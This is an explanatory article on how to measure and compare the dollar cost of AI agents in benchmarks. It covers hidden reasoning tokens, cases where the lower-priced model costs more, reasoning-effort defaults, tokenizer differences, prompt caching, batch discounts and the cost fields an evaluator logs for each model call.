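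The number of questions can change which method is cheaper. When users ask all their questions together, long context costs about $1.12 for an average novel regardless of the number of questions, while the cost of retrieval rises with each one. Long context becomes cheaper at around 50 questions, and NovelQA has between 5 and 100 per novel. Kapoor and colleagues do not regard the benchmark's design as a mistake, since asking the questions together is a good test of whether a model can use a long text, but it doesn't estimate the cost of a bot.

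Prompt caching has since changed figures like these by making it much cheaper to process the same text again. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares two ways for an assistant to remember a conversation of about 100,000 tokens. The assistant can re-send the full history with every question, or extract the important facts once and retrieve a few of them each time. With a 90% discount on cached input, re-sending the history to GPT-5 mini was cheaper until about the tenth question. Without the discount, the paper's figures imply that the memory system would be cheaper by the second. The memory system was also much less accurate, at 49% against 82%, so comparing costs was not enough to choose between them.

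*Savaal* (2025) reports a similar shift for a system that writes quiz questions about long documents. Its method became cheaper than re-sending the document at about 60 questions without caching and about 80 with caching.

Recent comparisons don't always include the caching discount. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small GPT-5.4 models on questions about factory safety. Putting all the equipment manuals in the prompt cost 26 times as much as retrieval and raised the share of correct answers from 65.4% to 73.1%. The paper's token counts and costs imply that it used the full price for every input token, although the manuals came in the same order each time and so suited caching. If every query had received a 90% discount on the manuals, the prompt method would have cost about 3 times as much as retrieval. But a factory where workers ask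 only a few questions a day might rarely get that discount, because providers don't store cached text indefinitely.

A buyer therefore needs a benchmark that resembles the planned use in its tasks, the number of questions per document, and the time between questions. The table below pairs common purposes with a suitable cost measure.

| Purpose | Cost measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing an agent to use now | The buyer's expected bill for its own workload |
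| Signing a long contract | The bill at contract prices, tested against cheaper rivals and higher usage |
| Publishing a comparison for many buyers | List prices on a stated date, with token counts |
| Tracking who can afford a capability | List price for the same level of performance on each date |
| Tracking technical efficiency | Computation or energy per task |
| Comparing scaffolds on one model | Token counts by type, or dollars from one fixed price list |
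| A developer comparing its own models | Its own cost to serve |

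## Counting hidden reasoning tokens and allowing for different tokenizers

An evaluator can't predict an agent's cost from list prices alone, because models use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* notes that charts of quality against cost typically use the price per million output tokens as the cost, which leaves out how many tokens each model needs. The largest differences come from reasoning tokens, which buyers pay for but often can't see. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, usually add a smaller difference, because the same text can produce different token counts in different models.

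### When the cheaper model costs more

If model X's price per token is a quarter of model Y's, X still costs more on any task where it uses over four times as many tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured how often this happens. They ran eight models on 12 sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and agent tasks, and compared every pair on each set. In 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks.

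Those figures come from the paper's second version (May 2026). The first version, from March, covered nine sets of single-answer tasks and found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). It also gives each model's total cost on each set, which shows where the reversals came from.

| Pairs of models | Comparisons | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran with reasoning off | 63 | 25 |
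| Two pairs with list prices within 13% of each other | 18 | 16 |
| All other pairs | 171 | 14 |

When the list prices of two reasoning models differed by at least half, the model with the lower list price actually cost more only 8% of the time. The rate could well be higher in the second version, which added agent tasks.

The 28-fold reversal also involves Haiku. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.47 and Haiku cost $7.84. The largest gap between two reasoning models in the first version was about ninefold, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $366.68 there, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41.23, even though its list price was about twice as high.

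Which of two models costs more can also change from one benchmark to the next. GPT-5.2 cost more than Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA ($68.67 against $41.23) but less on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition ($6.19 against $9.45). Chen and colleagues analyze cost separately from accuracy, so a reversal doesn't make the lower-priced model a bad purchase, since it may have solved more of the tasks.

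Their definition of list price is crude because it adds the input and output prices without weighting them. Output prices are several times higher and dominate the sum, even though input accounts for most of the cost of many agent runs. A better weighting would probably remove some reversals, but no fixed weighting can account for how many tokens each model will use.

The more recent *REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) shows a milder effect. It tested 26 models on 1,378 images of solar installation and vehicle repair. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $16.36 for the whole set, while GPT-6 Luna was in a group of models that cost $0.69 to $1.30. Opus's tokens are 40 times as expensive as Luna's on the price lists quoted earlier, but its total cost was only 13 to 24 times as high. If the team paid those prices, Luna used roughly two to three times as many tokens as Opus, although some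 of the difference may come from how each provider converts images into tokens.

Token prices can also explain nearly all of a cost gap. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared a small and a large model on 40 agent tasks. The large model used about 42,000 tokens and cost 3.5 to 4.1 cents per task. At the small model's token price, it would have cost 0.6 to 0.7 cents, about the same as the small model. Token counts alone would not have shown the cost gap.

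Evaluators can't easily predict costs instead of measuring them. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the cost of individual questions. Using each model's average cost as the prediction gave a mean error of 3.98 cents, and accounting for prompt length only reduced this to 3.94 cents. Using the costs of similar past questions reduced it to 3.06 cents.

### Single answers and agent runs

In one example from the paper's first version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly solved the same AIME lottery problem by similar methods. GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, and Gemini generated 12,335. At output prices of $14 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 and $3 for Gemini, Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much.

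To test whether reasoning caused the reversals, the team recalculated every cost as if reasoning tokens were free. The average number of reversed pairs per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. Reasoning tokens therefore explain most of the reversals on these tasks, but some remain because models also write visible answers of different lengths.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of an answer across benchmark runs with reasoning on. Someone who priced only the prompt and the visible answer in a run at that median would report about a nineteenth of its true cost.

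The share is usually smaller in an agent run, because the agent's history is billed again with each call. Models also differ in how many calls they make. In the second version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task, and they identify turns and reasoning as main causes of cost differences.

The number of turns and the cost per turn multiply, so the team needed a rule for dividing a cost gap between them. They used the Shapley value, which averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. Suppose one agent takes 10 turns at 2 cents each and another takes 20 turns at 3 cents each, for totals of 20 and 60 cents. The ten extra turns add 20 cents at the lower cost per turn and 30 cents at the higher one, an average of 25 cents. The higher cost per turn accounts for the other 15 cents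 of the 40-cent gap.

Scaffolds also differ in whether they send earlier reasoning back to the model. If they do, as Wani and colleagues point out, the reasoning from each step becomes input to every later step. The forty-call bug-fixing run cost $3.07. With another 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, it would cost $3.87 if the scaffold dropped those tokens after each call and $4.21 if it kept them.

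Dropping old reasoning can raise an agent's cost despite the saving calculated above, because the agent may have to work out the same things again. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested both policies on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. With a 32-billion-parameter model, dropping earlier reasoning cost 2.24 times as much as keeping it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it cost 1.70 times as much. The agents did about equally well under both policies. With the larger model, 7 of 52 runs reached the full score under either policy, and with the smaller one, 17 of 126 did so with the reasoning kept and 18 with it dropped. Evaluators should therefore record whether a scaffold keeps old reasoning, since this can change an agent's cost a lot without changing its accuracy.

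### What a buyer can see

APIs differ in how much of a model's reasoning they let the buyer see. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware and economics, Claude Opus 4.7 omits its reasoning from the response unless the buyer requests it, but the buyer pays for it either way.

Some APIs report reasoning tokens separately, while others give only a total for all output. When only a total was available, Perrault and colleagues estimated reasoning tokens by subtracting the tokens in the visible reply. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can count every token directly. On a sample of images, Perrault's team found that Qwen3.5-4B used an average of 3,064 reasoning tokens, four times as many as Gemma 4 E4B, another small model.

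Even an output total with no breakdown can indicate hidden reasoning. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) describes two problems from the 2025 AIME that Claude Sonnet answered correctly with about 10 output tokens each, too few to include any reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, the visible replies were still short, but total output was 755 and 1,627 tokens. The model may have memorized the 2025 answers from its training data. If so, a leaked benchmark makes a model look cheaper as well as more accurate.

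A reasoning-token count of zero is hard to interpret because some models automatically skip reasoning on some requests. Moon recorded zero reasoning tokens from Claude Sonnet 5 on a simple test request, but with the same settings, the model reasoned in 140 of 150 calls on AIME problems.

### Reasoning effort as part of the purchase

Many APIs have a reasoning effort setting, which changes how many tokens a model uses but not the price of each one. If the buyer doesn't set it, the provider applies a default, and defaults differ even between models from the same company. The table combines OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* with Moon's July 2026 survey of documentation and test responses.

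| Model | Default when the buyer doesn't set effort |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | No reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Medium effort |
| Claude Fable 5 | High effort, and the buyer can't switch reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High effort, but with reasoning off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High effort, and the model decides when to reason |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No effort setting |

If an evaluator moves an agent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol without setting the reasoning effort, the default changes from off to medium. Any difference in accuracy or cost then reflects both the new model and the new setting.

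Moon argues that buyers purchase a dated contract rather than a model, and that the effort setting is one of the contract's terms. In the main experiment, Sonnet 5 answered the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting omitted. Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent.

| | Effort set to high | Effort left out |
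|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Mean cost per call | 8.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Median cost | 4.2 cents | 4.1 cents |
| 95th percentile | 31.7 cents | 24.4 cents |
| Most expensive call | 58.7 cents | 53.3 cents |
| Cost per correct answer | 8.7 cents | 7.7 cents |

Setting effort to high cost 1.03 cents more per call (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.97 cents). Moon did not detect a difference in accuracy, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7, so a useful gain remains possible. The medians are nearly the same, so most of the extra cost came from a minority of long answers.

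In this experiment, two supposedly identical settings differed by 15% in mean cost after 150 calls each. A gap of that size between two agents on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is really cheaper. The result doesn't establish that naming the default makes a model reason more, because the explicit request always came first in the queue and conditions on the provider's side may have changed between requests. The experiment also doesn't compare high effort with low effort.

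Rare, very expensive calls make small benchmarks even less reliable. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems in one call each, for about $6.47 in total. One call cost $1.99, and without it the mean would have been 15.5 cents instead of 21.6. Cost can also vary widely between calls on the same problem. On one AIME problem, some of Sonnet's wrong answers at high effort cost less than a tenth of a cent, while its only correct answer cost 39 cents.

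Moon also ran GPT-5.4 mini at low and high effort, but on only five problems. High effort cost four times as much, and both settings solved four of the five. Wani and colleagues have broader evidence, mostly from Artificial Analysis data. They score each increase in effort by dividing the change in accuracy by the growth in generated tokens, so readers can infer the token growth from their results.

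| Model and change in effort | Benchmark | Accuracy change (points) | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | GPQA Diamond (science) | +0.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | Humanity's Last Exam | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro | +1.5 | 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | AIME 2025 | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.5 | 3.3 times |
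| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | GPQA Diamond | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | Humanity's Last Exam | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

Wani and colleagues interpret the two losses as overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct answer. The losses could also be due to chance, since GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and a drop of 1.7 points is only three or four of them. The growth in tokens is much clearer than the changes in accuracy, and it is large enough to change how models rank on cost. On MMLU-Pro, a rival that cost three times as much as GPT-5.2 at medium effort would be far cheaper than GPT-5.2 at its top setting.

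A published cost therefore needs at least three details about the request:

- **Reasoning effort.** Evaluators should set it explicitly where possible. If they rely on the default, they should say so and give the date.
- **Output limit.** A model that reaches the limit stops, and the buyer pays for its tokens even if it hasn't answered. This happened to Sonnet on one problem in Moon's preliminary runs, though no call came close to the 64,000-token limit without finishing in the main experiment. A lower limit makes a model look cheaper and can make it look less accurate.
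- **Served model.** The name in a request may be an alias. In Moon's tests, "gpt-5.4-mini" led to a version dated 17 March 2026, and a provider can later point the same name at another version.

### Whether a hidden count is correct

Moon calculated the cost of each provider's calls from the reported token counts, and the totals matched the changes in the account balances to the cent. This shows that the providers charged for the tokens they reported, but not that the models generated those tokens. A buyer can use the provider's tokenizer to count the tokens in a visible reply, but when the provider withholds the text, only the provider can count them.

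Repeated testing helps less than expected because even accurately reported token counts vary widely between runs. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on the same AIME problems. The run with the most reasoning tokens used an average of 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and at most 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation for a single problem averaged 29% of the mean.

Suppose a provider started adding 10% to every count. To notice the change on one such problem, a buyer would need the difference between two averages to be about twice its standard error:

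2 × 0.29 × √(2/n) = 0.10

This gives n ≈ 67 calls before the change and 67 after it. A buyer who saw the rise still couldn't tell whether the provider had inflated its counts or updated the model. If the provider had added 10% from the beginning, the buyer would have no uninflated baseline to compare with.

An audit needs the provider's cooperation. In one approach, the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden text with each response. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text, but the provider can't change the text afterwards without changing the fingerprint. An auditor then requests a few randomly chosen pieces of the text and checks that they match the fingerprint and that the total number of pieces agrees with the bill.

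Such a check proves that a text of the right length exists, but a provider could still pad its reasoning with filler. The auditor therefore also has to judge whether the pieces of text are relevant to the question and the answer. CoIn, an audit scheme proposed in 2025, checks both the token count and the relevance.

Relevance is hard to judge because genuine reasoning can look like padding. *Think or Remember* records a run in which an agent produced an identical block of 371 tokens at its 60th and 66th calls. An auditor who treated repetition as fraud would have flagged it. A dishonest provider, meanwhile, could have a cheap model write filler that stays on topic. Auditors therefore have to trade false accusations against missed cheating when they decide how strict to make the test.

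These weaknesses could let a provider overstate its token counts without buyers noticing, but they are not evidence that any particular provider does. A benchmark can still report what a buyer paid, since that depends only on the bill. It should label hidden token counts as provider-reported, particularly if it uses them to estimate how much computation a model needed.

### The same text in different tokens

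Suppose two models have exactly the same input and output text. The first model's price is $5 per million tokens, and its tokenizer splits the text into 1.00 million tokens, so the total cost is $5.00. The second model's price is $4 per million tokens, but its tokenizer splits the text into 1.35 million tokens, so the total cost is $5.40. At these prices, the second model would be cheaper only if its tokenizer produced less than 25% more tokens than the first.

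A provider can change the tokenizer between versions of a model. SemiAnalysis reports that Opus 4.7 came with a new one, and that Anthropic acknowledged it could raise token use by up to 35%. SemiAnalysis calls this an implicit 35% price increase, but the actual increase may be smaller because token growth depends on the text and a better model may need fewer steps. If every token count in the four-call bug-fixing run rose by 35%, its cost would go from 24 to 32 cents even though list prices stayed the same.

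How much token counts differ between tokenizers depends on the type of text, because developers build each tokenizer from a sample of text and give frequent strings their own tokens. Words from a language that was rare in the sample break into many short pieces. Counts usually differ only modestly for program code, but they can differ severalfold for some languages. Evaluators comparing coding agents can often ignore this difference unless the agents' costs are close. For customer-service agents that work in Burmese or Amharic, the tokenizer could determine which agent is cheaper.

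An evaluator who multiplies each model's reported tokens by that model's own prices does not need to correct for different tokenizers. The token counts already include the tokenizer's effect, so adjusting them would count it twice. Problems arise when someone uses one model's token counts to estimate another's cost, or treats a token as the same amount of text for every model.

Equal token limits cause a similar problem. Suppose two models are each limited to 64,000 output tokens, and one model's tokenizer produces 35% more tokens for the same text. That model can write only as much text as the other fits into about 47,000 tokens, so it may run out of space on long tasks for a reason unrelated to its ability.

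Evaluators can measure the tokenizer difference by running the same visible text, such as a benchmark's task descriptions and source files, through both tokenizers. They can't do this with hidden reasoning, so a difference between two providers' reasoning counts reflects both how much each model reasoned and how each provider counts tokens. In the largest gaps, most of the difference still comes from the amount of reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that one model may use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another on the same question. Even if the first model's tokenizer produced 35% more tokens for the same text, that model would have written more than seven times as much reasoning.

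## Accounting for prompt caching and batch discounts

Prompt caching can cut the input cost of a long agent run by more than 85%, but not all evaluators apply the discount. Providers also offer batch discounts on requests that can wait, though few agents can use them.

### How prompt caching works

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate values for each token. These values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 20,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same in both, so the provider can store them after the first request and reuse them for the second. The match has to be exact because changing one word alters the values for everything after it, and the provider then has to process the rest of the prompt again.

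According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the system checks each request for a stored copy of the prompt's opening, up to a point that the developer or the API has marked. If it finds one, the buyer pays the read price for that part. If not, the system processes the full prompt and stores the opening once the response starts. The prompt begins with the tool descriptions, followed by the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the conversation. A scaffold that changes its tool list mid-run therefore loses the benefit of everything stored so far.

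According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, caching does not change the text the model returns. An evaluator can therefore price the same run with or without the discount and keep the same accuracy score.

The table gives the rules of three providers, with prices as a share of the ordinary input price.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How caching starts | The developer requests it | OpenAI or the developer chooses what to store | Automatic with no guaranteed saving, or on request with a guaranteed discount |
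| Write price and lifetime | 125% for 5 minutes, 200% for an hour | 125% for 30 minutes, 250% for at least 12 hours | No separate write price, but storage costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour |
| Read price | 10% for most models, 5% for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 2.5% for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 10% (GPT-5.2, January 2026) | 10% |
| Minimum prompt | 1,024 tokens (Sonnet 4.5, January 2026) | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

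The write prices for Anthropic and OpenAI come from their current documentation. The entries marked January 2026 and the whole Google column come from *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026), so those values may have changed since. Anthropic restarts the cache lifetime at no charge each time a request reads the stored text.

Caching discounts have grown quickly. OpenAI took 50% off repeated input when it introduced caching in October 2024, and Anthropic now takes up to 97.5% off. Anthropic charges the same $0.20 per million cached tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, whose ordinary input prices are $2, $4 and $8 per million.

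### A 50-turn run with and without caching

Suppose an agent takes 50 turns and adds 2,000 tokens to its prompt each time, at an input price of $5 per million tokens. The first call contains 2,000 tokens and the last contains 100,000, so the total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 input tokens

Without caching, this input costs $12.75. With caching, each turn writes its 2,000 new tokens and reads everything before them, which makes 100,000 written tokens and 2,450,000 read tokens. If writes cost 125% of the input price and reads cost 10%, the total is

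0.1 × $6.25 + 2.45 × $0.50 = $1.85

These are Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5. The table below applies other caching terms to the same run but keeps the ordinary input price at $5.

| Caching terms | Input cost |
|---|---|
| No caching | $12.75 |
| Reads at 50%, no extra charge for writes (OpenAI in 2024) | $6.63 |
| Reads at 10%, writes at 200% (Anthropic's one-hour option) | $2.23 |
| Reads at 10%, writes at 125% | $1.85 |
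| Reads at 5%, writes at 125% (as for Opus 5.5) | $1.24 |
| Reads at 2.5%, writes at 125% (as for Fable 5.2) | $0.93 |

Longer runs save more. For n turns that each add the same amount, with writes at 125% and reads at 10%, the cost with caching as a share of the cost without it is

(2 × 1.25 + 0.1 × (n − 1)) / (n + 1)

Caching raises the input cost of a single call by 25%, because the buyer pays for a cache write that no later call reads. Over longer runs it lowers the input cost, to 48% of the uncached cost at five turns, 31% at ten and 15% at fifty. An evaluator who ignores caching therefore overstates the input cost of a five-turn agent about twofold and that of a fifty-turn agent about sevenfold.

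Ignoring caching can also exaggerate the cost gap between models. With caching, the input for the 50-turn run would cost $0.74 on Sonnet 5 and $1.49 on Fable 5.2, about twice as much. At full input prices, it would cost $5.10 on Sonnet 5 and $20.40 on Fable 5.2, four times as much.

### Savings measured on research agents

Lumer and colleagues measured how much caching saves in practice. Their agents, each with a 10,000-token system prompt, searched the web to answer questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks. The team switched caching off by putting a random identifier at the start of the prompt, so that no two prompts began alike. In other conditions, they placed identifiers further down to cache only the system prompt or to keep tool results out of the cache. They ran 40 sessions per model in each condition.

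| Model | Saving, everything cached | Saving, system prompt only | Saving, tool results excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 45.9% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 41.4% | 27.8% |

The paper's headline savings of 41% to 80% are based on one caching method per model. GPT-4o saved less than GPT-5.2 mainly because its cached input cost half the normal price instead of a tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same 90% discount as GPT-5.2 but saved only about half as much, probably because Google's automatic caching often missed.

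These percentages may not apply to other agents. They also leave out part of the cost of writing to the cache, because the team filled it with warm-up calls and recorded those writes separately. Some of the measured saving may come from differences between sessions. As a control, the team tested 500-token system prompts, which are too short to cache, and still recorded savings of 10% to 45%. Conversation histories that grew past the minimum length for caching could explain some of this, as could agents that happened to do less work.

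The large system prompt also made up most of the input, so caching anything else made little difference. The team recommends caching only stable text such as the system prompt, but this would be expensive for an agent with a long history. If the 50-turn agent cached only its first 2,000 tokens, its input would cost $12.31, a saving of 3%.

### When caching changes which agent is cheaper

Some agent designs benefit much more from caching than others, which can reverse their order on cost. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, gave agents a chain of files to follow. Each file contained a number and the name of the next file, and the agent had to report the sum. One agent re-sent its full history on every call. Another sent a compact summary of the run, which its scaffold rebuilt every five steps, plus the last five steps in full. These are the averages for chains of 60 files:

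| | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run without caching | $2.03 | $0.74 |
| Cost per run with caching | $0.374 | $0.66 |
| Cache reads per run | 501,000 | 46,000 |
| Cache writes per run | 41,000 | 158,000 |

The full-history agent only adds text to the end of its prompt, so almost everything it sends is a cache read. When the other agent's scaffold rebuilds the summary, it changes text that the provider has already cached, and the provider has to write to the cache again. Rebuilding every 20 steps instead of every five lowered the cost to $0.55, which was still more than the cost of the full-history agent.

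These costs come from only three runs per design. With caching, the full-history agent succeeded in one run and the summary agent in all three, so the summary agent cost less per solved task ($0.66 against $1.12).

In the paper's tests on chains of 120 files, caching reversed which of two working designs cost less. A scratchpad agent kept the full history and wrote down a running total at each step. Without caching, it cost $6.94 per run and the summary agent cost $1.93. With caching, the scratchpad agent cost $1.04 and the summary agent $1.76. Both agents solved at least 83% of their runs with and without caching, although two of the four averages again come from only three runs. The order with caching is better established, because in a later test with 30 runs each, both agents solved every run, at $0.97 for the scratchpad and $1.59 for the summary.

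An agent gets these savings only if its prompts have the right layout. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent the full history as a single block that the scaffold rebuilt on each call, the provider found no stored text to reuse. The run cost $2.06, slightly more than without caching, because the provider charged the write price for 512,521 tokens. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, reports a similar problem with requests that shared an opening of up to 45,000 tokens but ended with different questions. These requests never produced a cache read, and each incurred a charge for writing the whole prompt. This is only one user's report, but evaluators can check their own logs for runs with many cache writes and no reads.

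### How an agent's spending divides by token type

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tests how the wording of a task affects its cost, using 2,700 runs of an agent on the model Kimi K3. The runs covered five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 96.3% of the input came from the cache.

| Token type | Share of tokens | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | about 94% | 35.5% |
| Fresh input | about 4% | 13.4% |
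| Output | 2.7% | 51.1% |

The cache-read shares and fresh input's share of tokens follow from the other figures, which Smékal reports. At full input prices, the same runs would have cost about four times as much, and output would have been an eighth of the cost instead of half.

Cache reads and fresh input together made up 49% of spending, so a scaffold that trimmed its input without breaking the cache could save a lot, contrary to Smékal's conclusion that shortening the input can save only a small part of the cost.

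The split varies between agents and price lists. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared two scaffolds that ran Claude Opus on private coding tasks. In one, cache reads made up 58% of the cost, cache writes 17% and output 25%. In the other, the shares were 65%, 14% and 21%. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) found that cache reads and writes together made up about 80% of the bill for its runs on Claude models.

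Each cache read is cheap, but together they can make up most of the cost difference between two scaffolds. In *Harness or Model?*, one scaffold cost $164 more than the other at list prices, and cache reads accounted for $124 of that.

### How benchmarks treat cached input

Published benchmarks handle caching in different ways:

- Wu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *EEGAgentBench*, which tests agents on recordings of brain activity, charged every input token at the full price.
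- Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, which asks agents to predict laboratory results, charged cache reads and writes at their own prices.
- Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, which tests agents on finding faults in physical systems, used a price for cached input but no separate price for writes.

At Opus 5 prices, these methods would put the input cost of the 50-turn run at $12.75, $1.85 and $1.73 respectively.

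Charging full prices favors agents that finish in a few turns or keep their prompts short by summarizing. It also favors models whose providers, such as some hosts of open-weight models, offer little or no cache discount. In EEGAgentBench, the five best models typically made about 13 tool calls on each of the two tasks with long recordings, while the five worst made three or none. Full prices therefore probably overstated the costs of the best models the most.

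The top of that benchmark's Pareto frontier would probably stay the same with caching. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score (0.631), so it stays on the frontier at any price. MiniMax-M3 came second with 0.530 and cost $93.80. Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.529 and cost over $800, so it could join the frontier only if its cost fell by more than 88% while MiniMax-M3's stayed the same. Caching is unlikely to save that much in runs of this length.

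Using actual cache prices favors long runs, scaffolds that leave their history unchanged, and providers with large discounts. This is the right choice for a buyer who will get the same discounts. The choice matters a lot for agents like those of Tu and colleagues, which averaged 197 tool calls per scored run on the public tasks. Using full prices could have inflated their costs several times over.

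Evaluators can also report more than one figure. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives the cost of its agents' answers with no input cached, with all input cached, and as billed. For the 50-turn run, the three figures would be $12.75, $1.28 and $1.85. The billed figure is essential because only it reflects differences in cache use between agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's full-history agent was billed less than the summary agent, though it would cost more with either no input cached or all of it cached.

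### Parallel runs, pauses and edited histories

The billed cost also depends on when the evaluator launches the tasks. Anthropic stores a prompt's opening only once the response starts. If an evaluator launches 500 tasks at the same moment with the same 10,000-token system prompt, the evaluator pays to store that prompt 500 times, which costs $31.25 at Opus 5 prices. If the evaluator starts one task and launches the rest after its response begins, the rest can read the stored copy and the total falls to $2.56. The difference is about 6 cents per task, which is small relative to the cost of a 50-turn run but could be most of the bill for a task that takes a single call.

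Earlier runs can also affect the cost if they leave text in the cache. Lumer and colleagues waited more than 24 hours between conditions so that cached text would expire.

Pauses within a run can be expensive. Anthropic measures the five-minute lifetime from the start of the request that last wrote or read the stored text. If the model takes four minutes to respond, the scaffold has about one minute left to run a tool and make the next call. In the 50-turn example, a long pause before the last turn would mean writing 98,000 tokens again, adding 56 cents, or 30%. Using one-hour writes throughout would avoid this for an extra 38 cents. If every tool took more than five minutes, the agent would never read from the cache and its input would cost $15.94, more than without caching.

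An agent with slow tools may therefore do better on OpenAI's models, where the default cache lifetime is 30 minutes. But rate limits and overloaded servers also cause pauses, so evaluators should check for these before they attribute a high bill to the agent's design.

Scaffolds can also lose the discount when they edit the history. Lumer and colleagues warn that summarizing or deleting old tool results breaks the cache, as does putting the current time at the top of the system prompt. Suppose an agent's history has reached 60,000 tokens and the scaffold deletes the oldest 30,000. At Opus 5 prices, writing the remaining 30,000 tokens to the cache on the next call costs 18.75 cents, whereas reading all 60,000 from the cache would have cost 3 cents. Each later call is 1.5 cents cheaper, so the deletion pays for itself after 11 more calls.

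If cache reads cost 5% of the input price, the deletion would take 23 calls to pay for itself, and at 2.5% it would take 48. Without caching, it would save 15 cents on the next call. So when providers cut the price of cache reads, scaffolds that keep their full history become cheaper relative to those that shorten it.

### Batch discounts

A batch is a set of requests that the buyer submits together and whose results may take hours. Claude API Cookbook's unofficial guide, *Claude Prompt Caching, Explained*, lists Anthropic's batch discount as 50%. Anthropic confirms that the discount combines with its cache prices.

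Agents can seldom use batches because each request depends on the previous reply. If every batch took two hours, a 50-turn run would take more than four days. An evaluator could run hundreds of tasks in parallel and send one turn of each per batch, but would have to keep every task's files and programs available between turns.

The cached text would also often expire between batches. At half price without caching, the input for the 50-turn run would cost $6.38, more than three times the $1.85 it costs at the standard price with caching. Counting only input, batches without caching are cheaper for runs of up to four turns, and standard requests with caching are cheaper for longer runs.

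Batches work well for tasks that need only one reply, such as answering a math question or grading an agent's finished work. Whether the discount belongs in a cost-adjusted score depends on who will use the score. Evaluators should exclude it if buyers will use the agents interactively, even if the evaluators saved money by running the benchmark in batches. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on building 3D scenes, uses standard API prices throughout. If buyers can wait overnight, evaluators can include the discount for every system that could use it.

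### What to log

An evaluator can apply a different caching rule later, or re-price the run, only if the log keeps the types of token separate. *Progressive Disclosure* points out that earlier work on the same design had combined fresh input, cache writes and cache reads in a single field. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) avoided such problems by fixing its list of cost fields before the experiment began. A log should include the following for each model call:

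- **Identifiers:** the agent, task and attempt, plus the provider's ID for the response. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used logs that repeated the same token counts on several lines, and adding up every line inflated the total by up to 3.49 times.
- **Service:** the exact model version, the provider, the reasoning effort, and whether the request was standard or batch.
- **Timing:** the start and end of the call, which show whether a pause outlasted the cache and whether a peak price applied.
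- **Input tokens:** fresh input, cache reads and cache writes, with a separate count for each write lifetime, as in *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that its API reports cache reads in a field called "cached_tokens".
- **Output tokens:** the total, and the reasoning tokens if the provider reports them.
- **Cost:** the provider's own figure, if it returns one, and the evaluator's calculation.

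The evaluator should also save the price list with its date and source. Token totals for a whole run are not enough, because some prices depend on the length of each prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that length.

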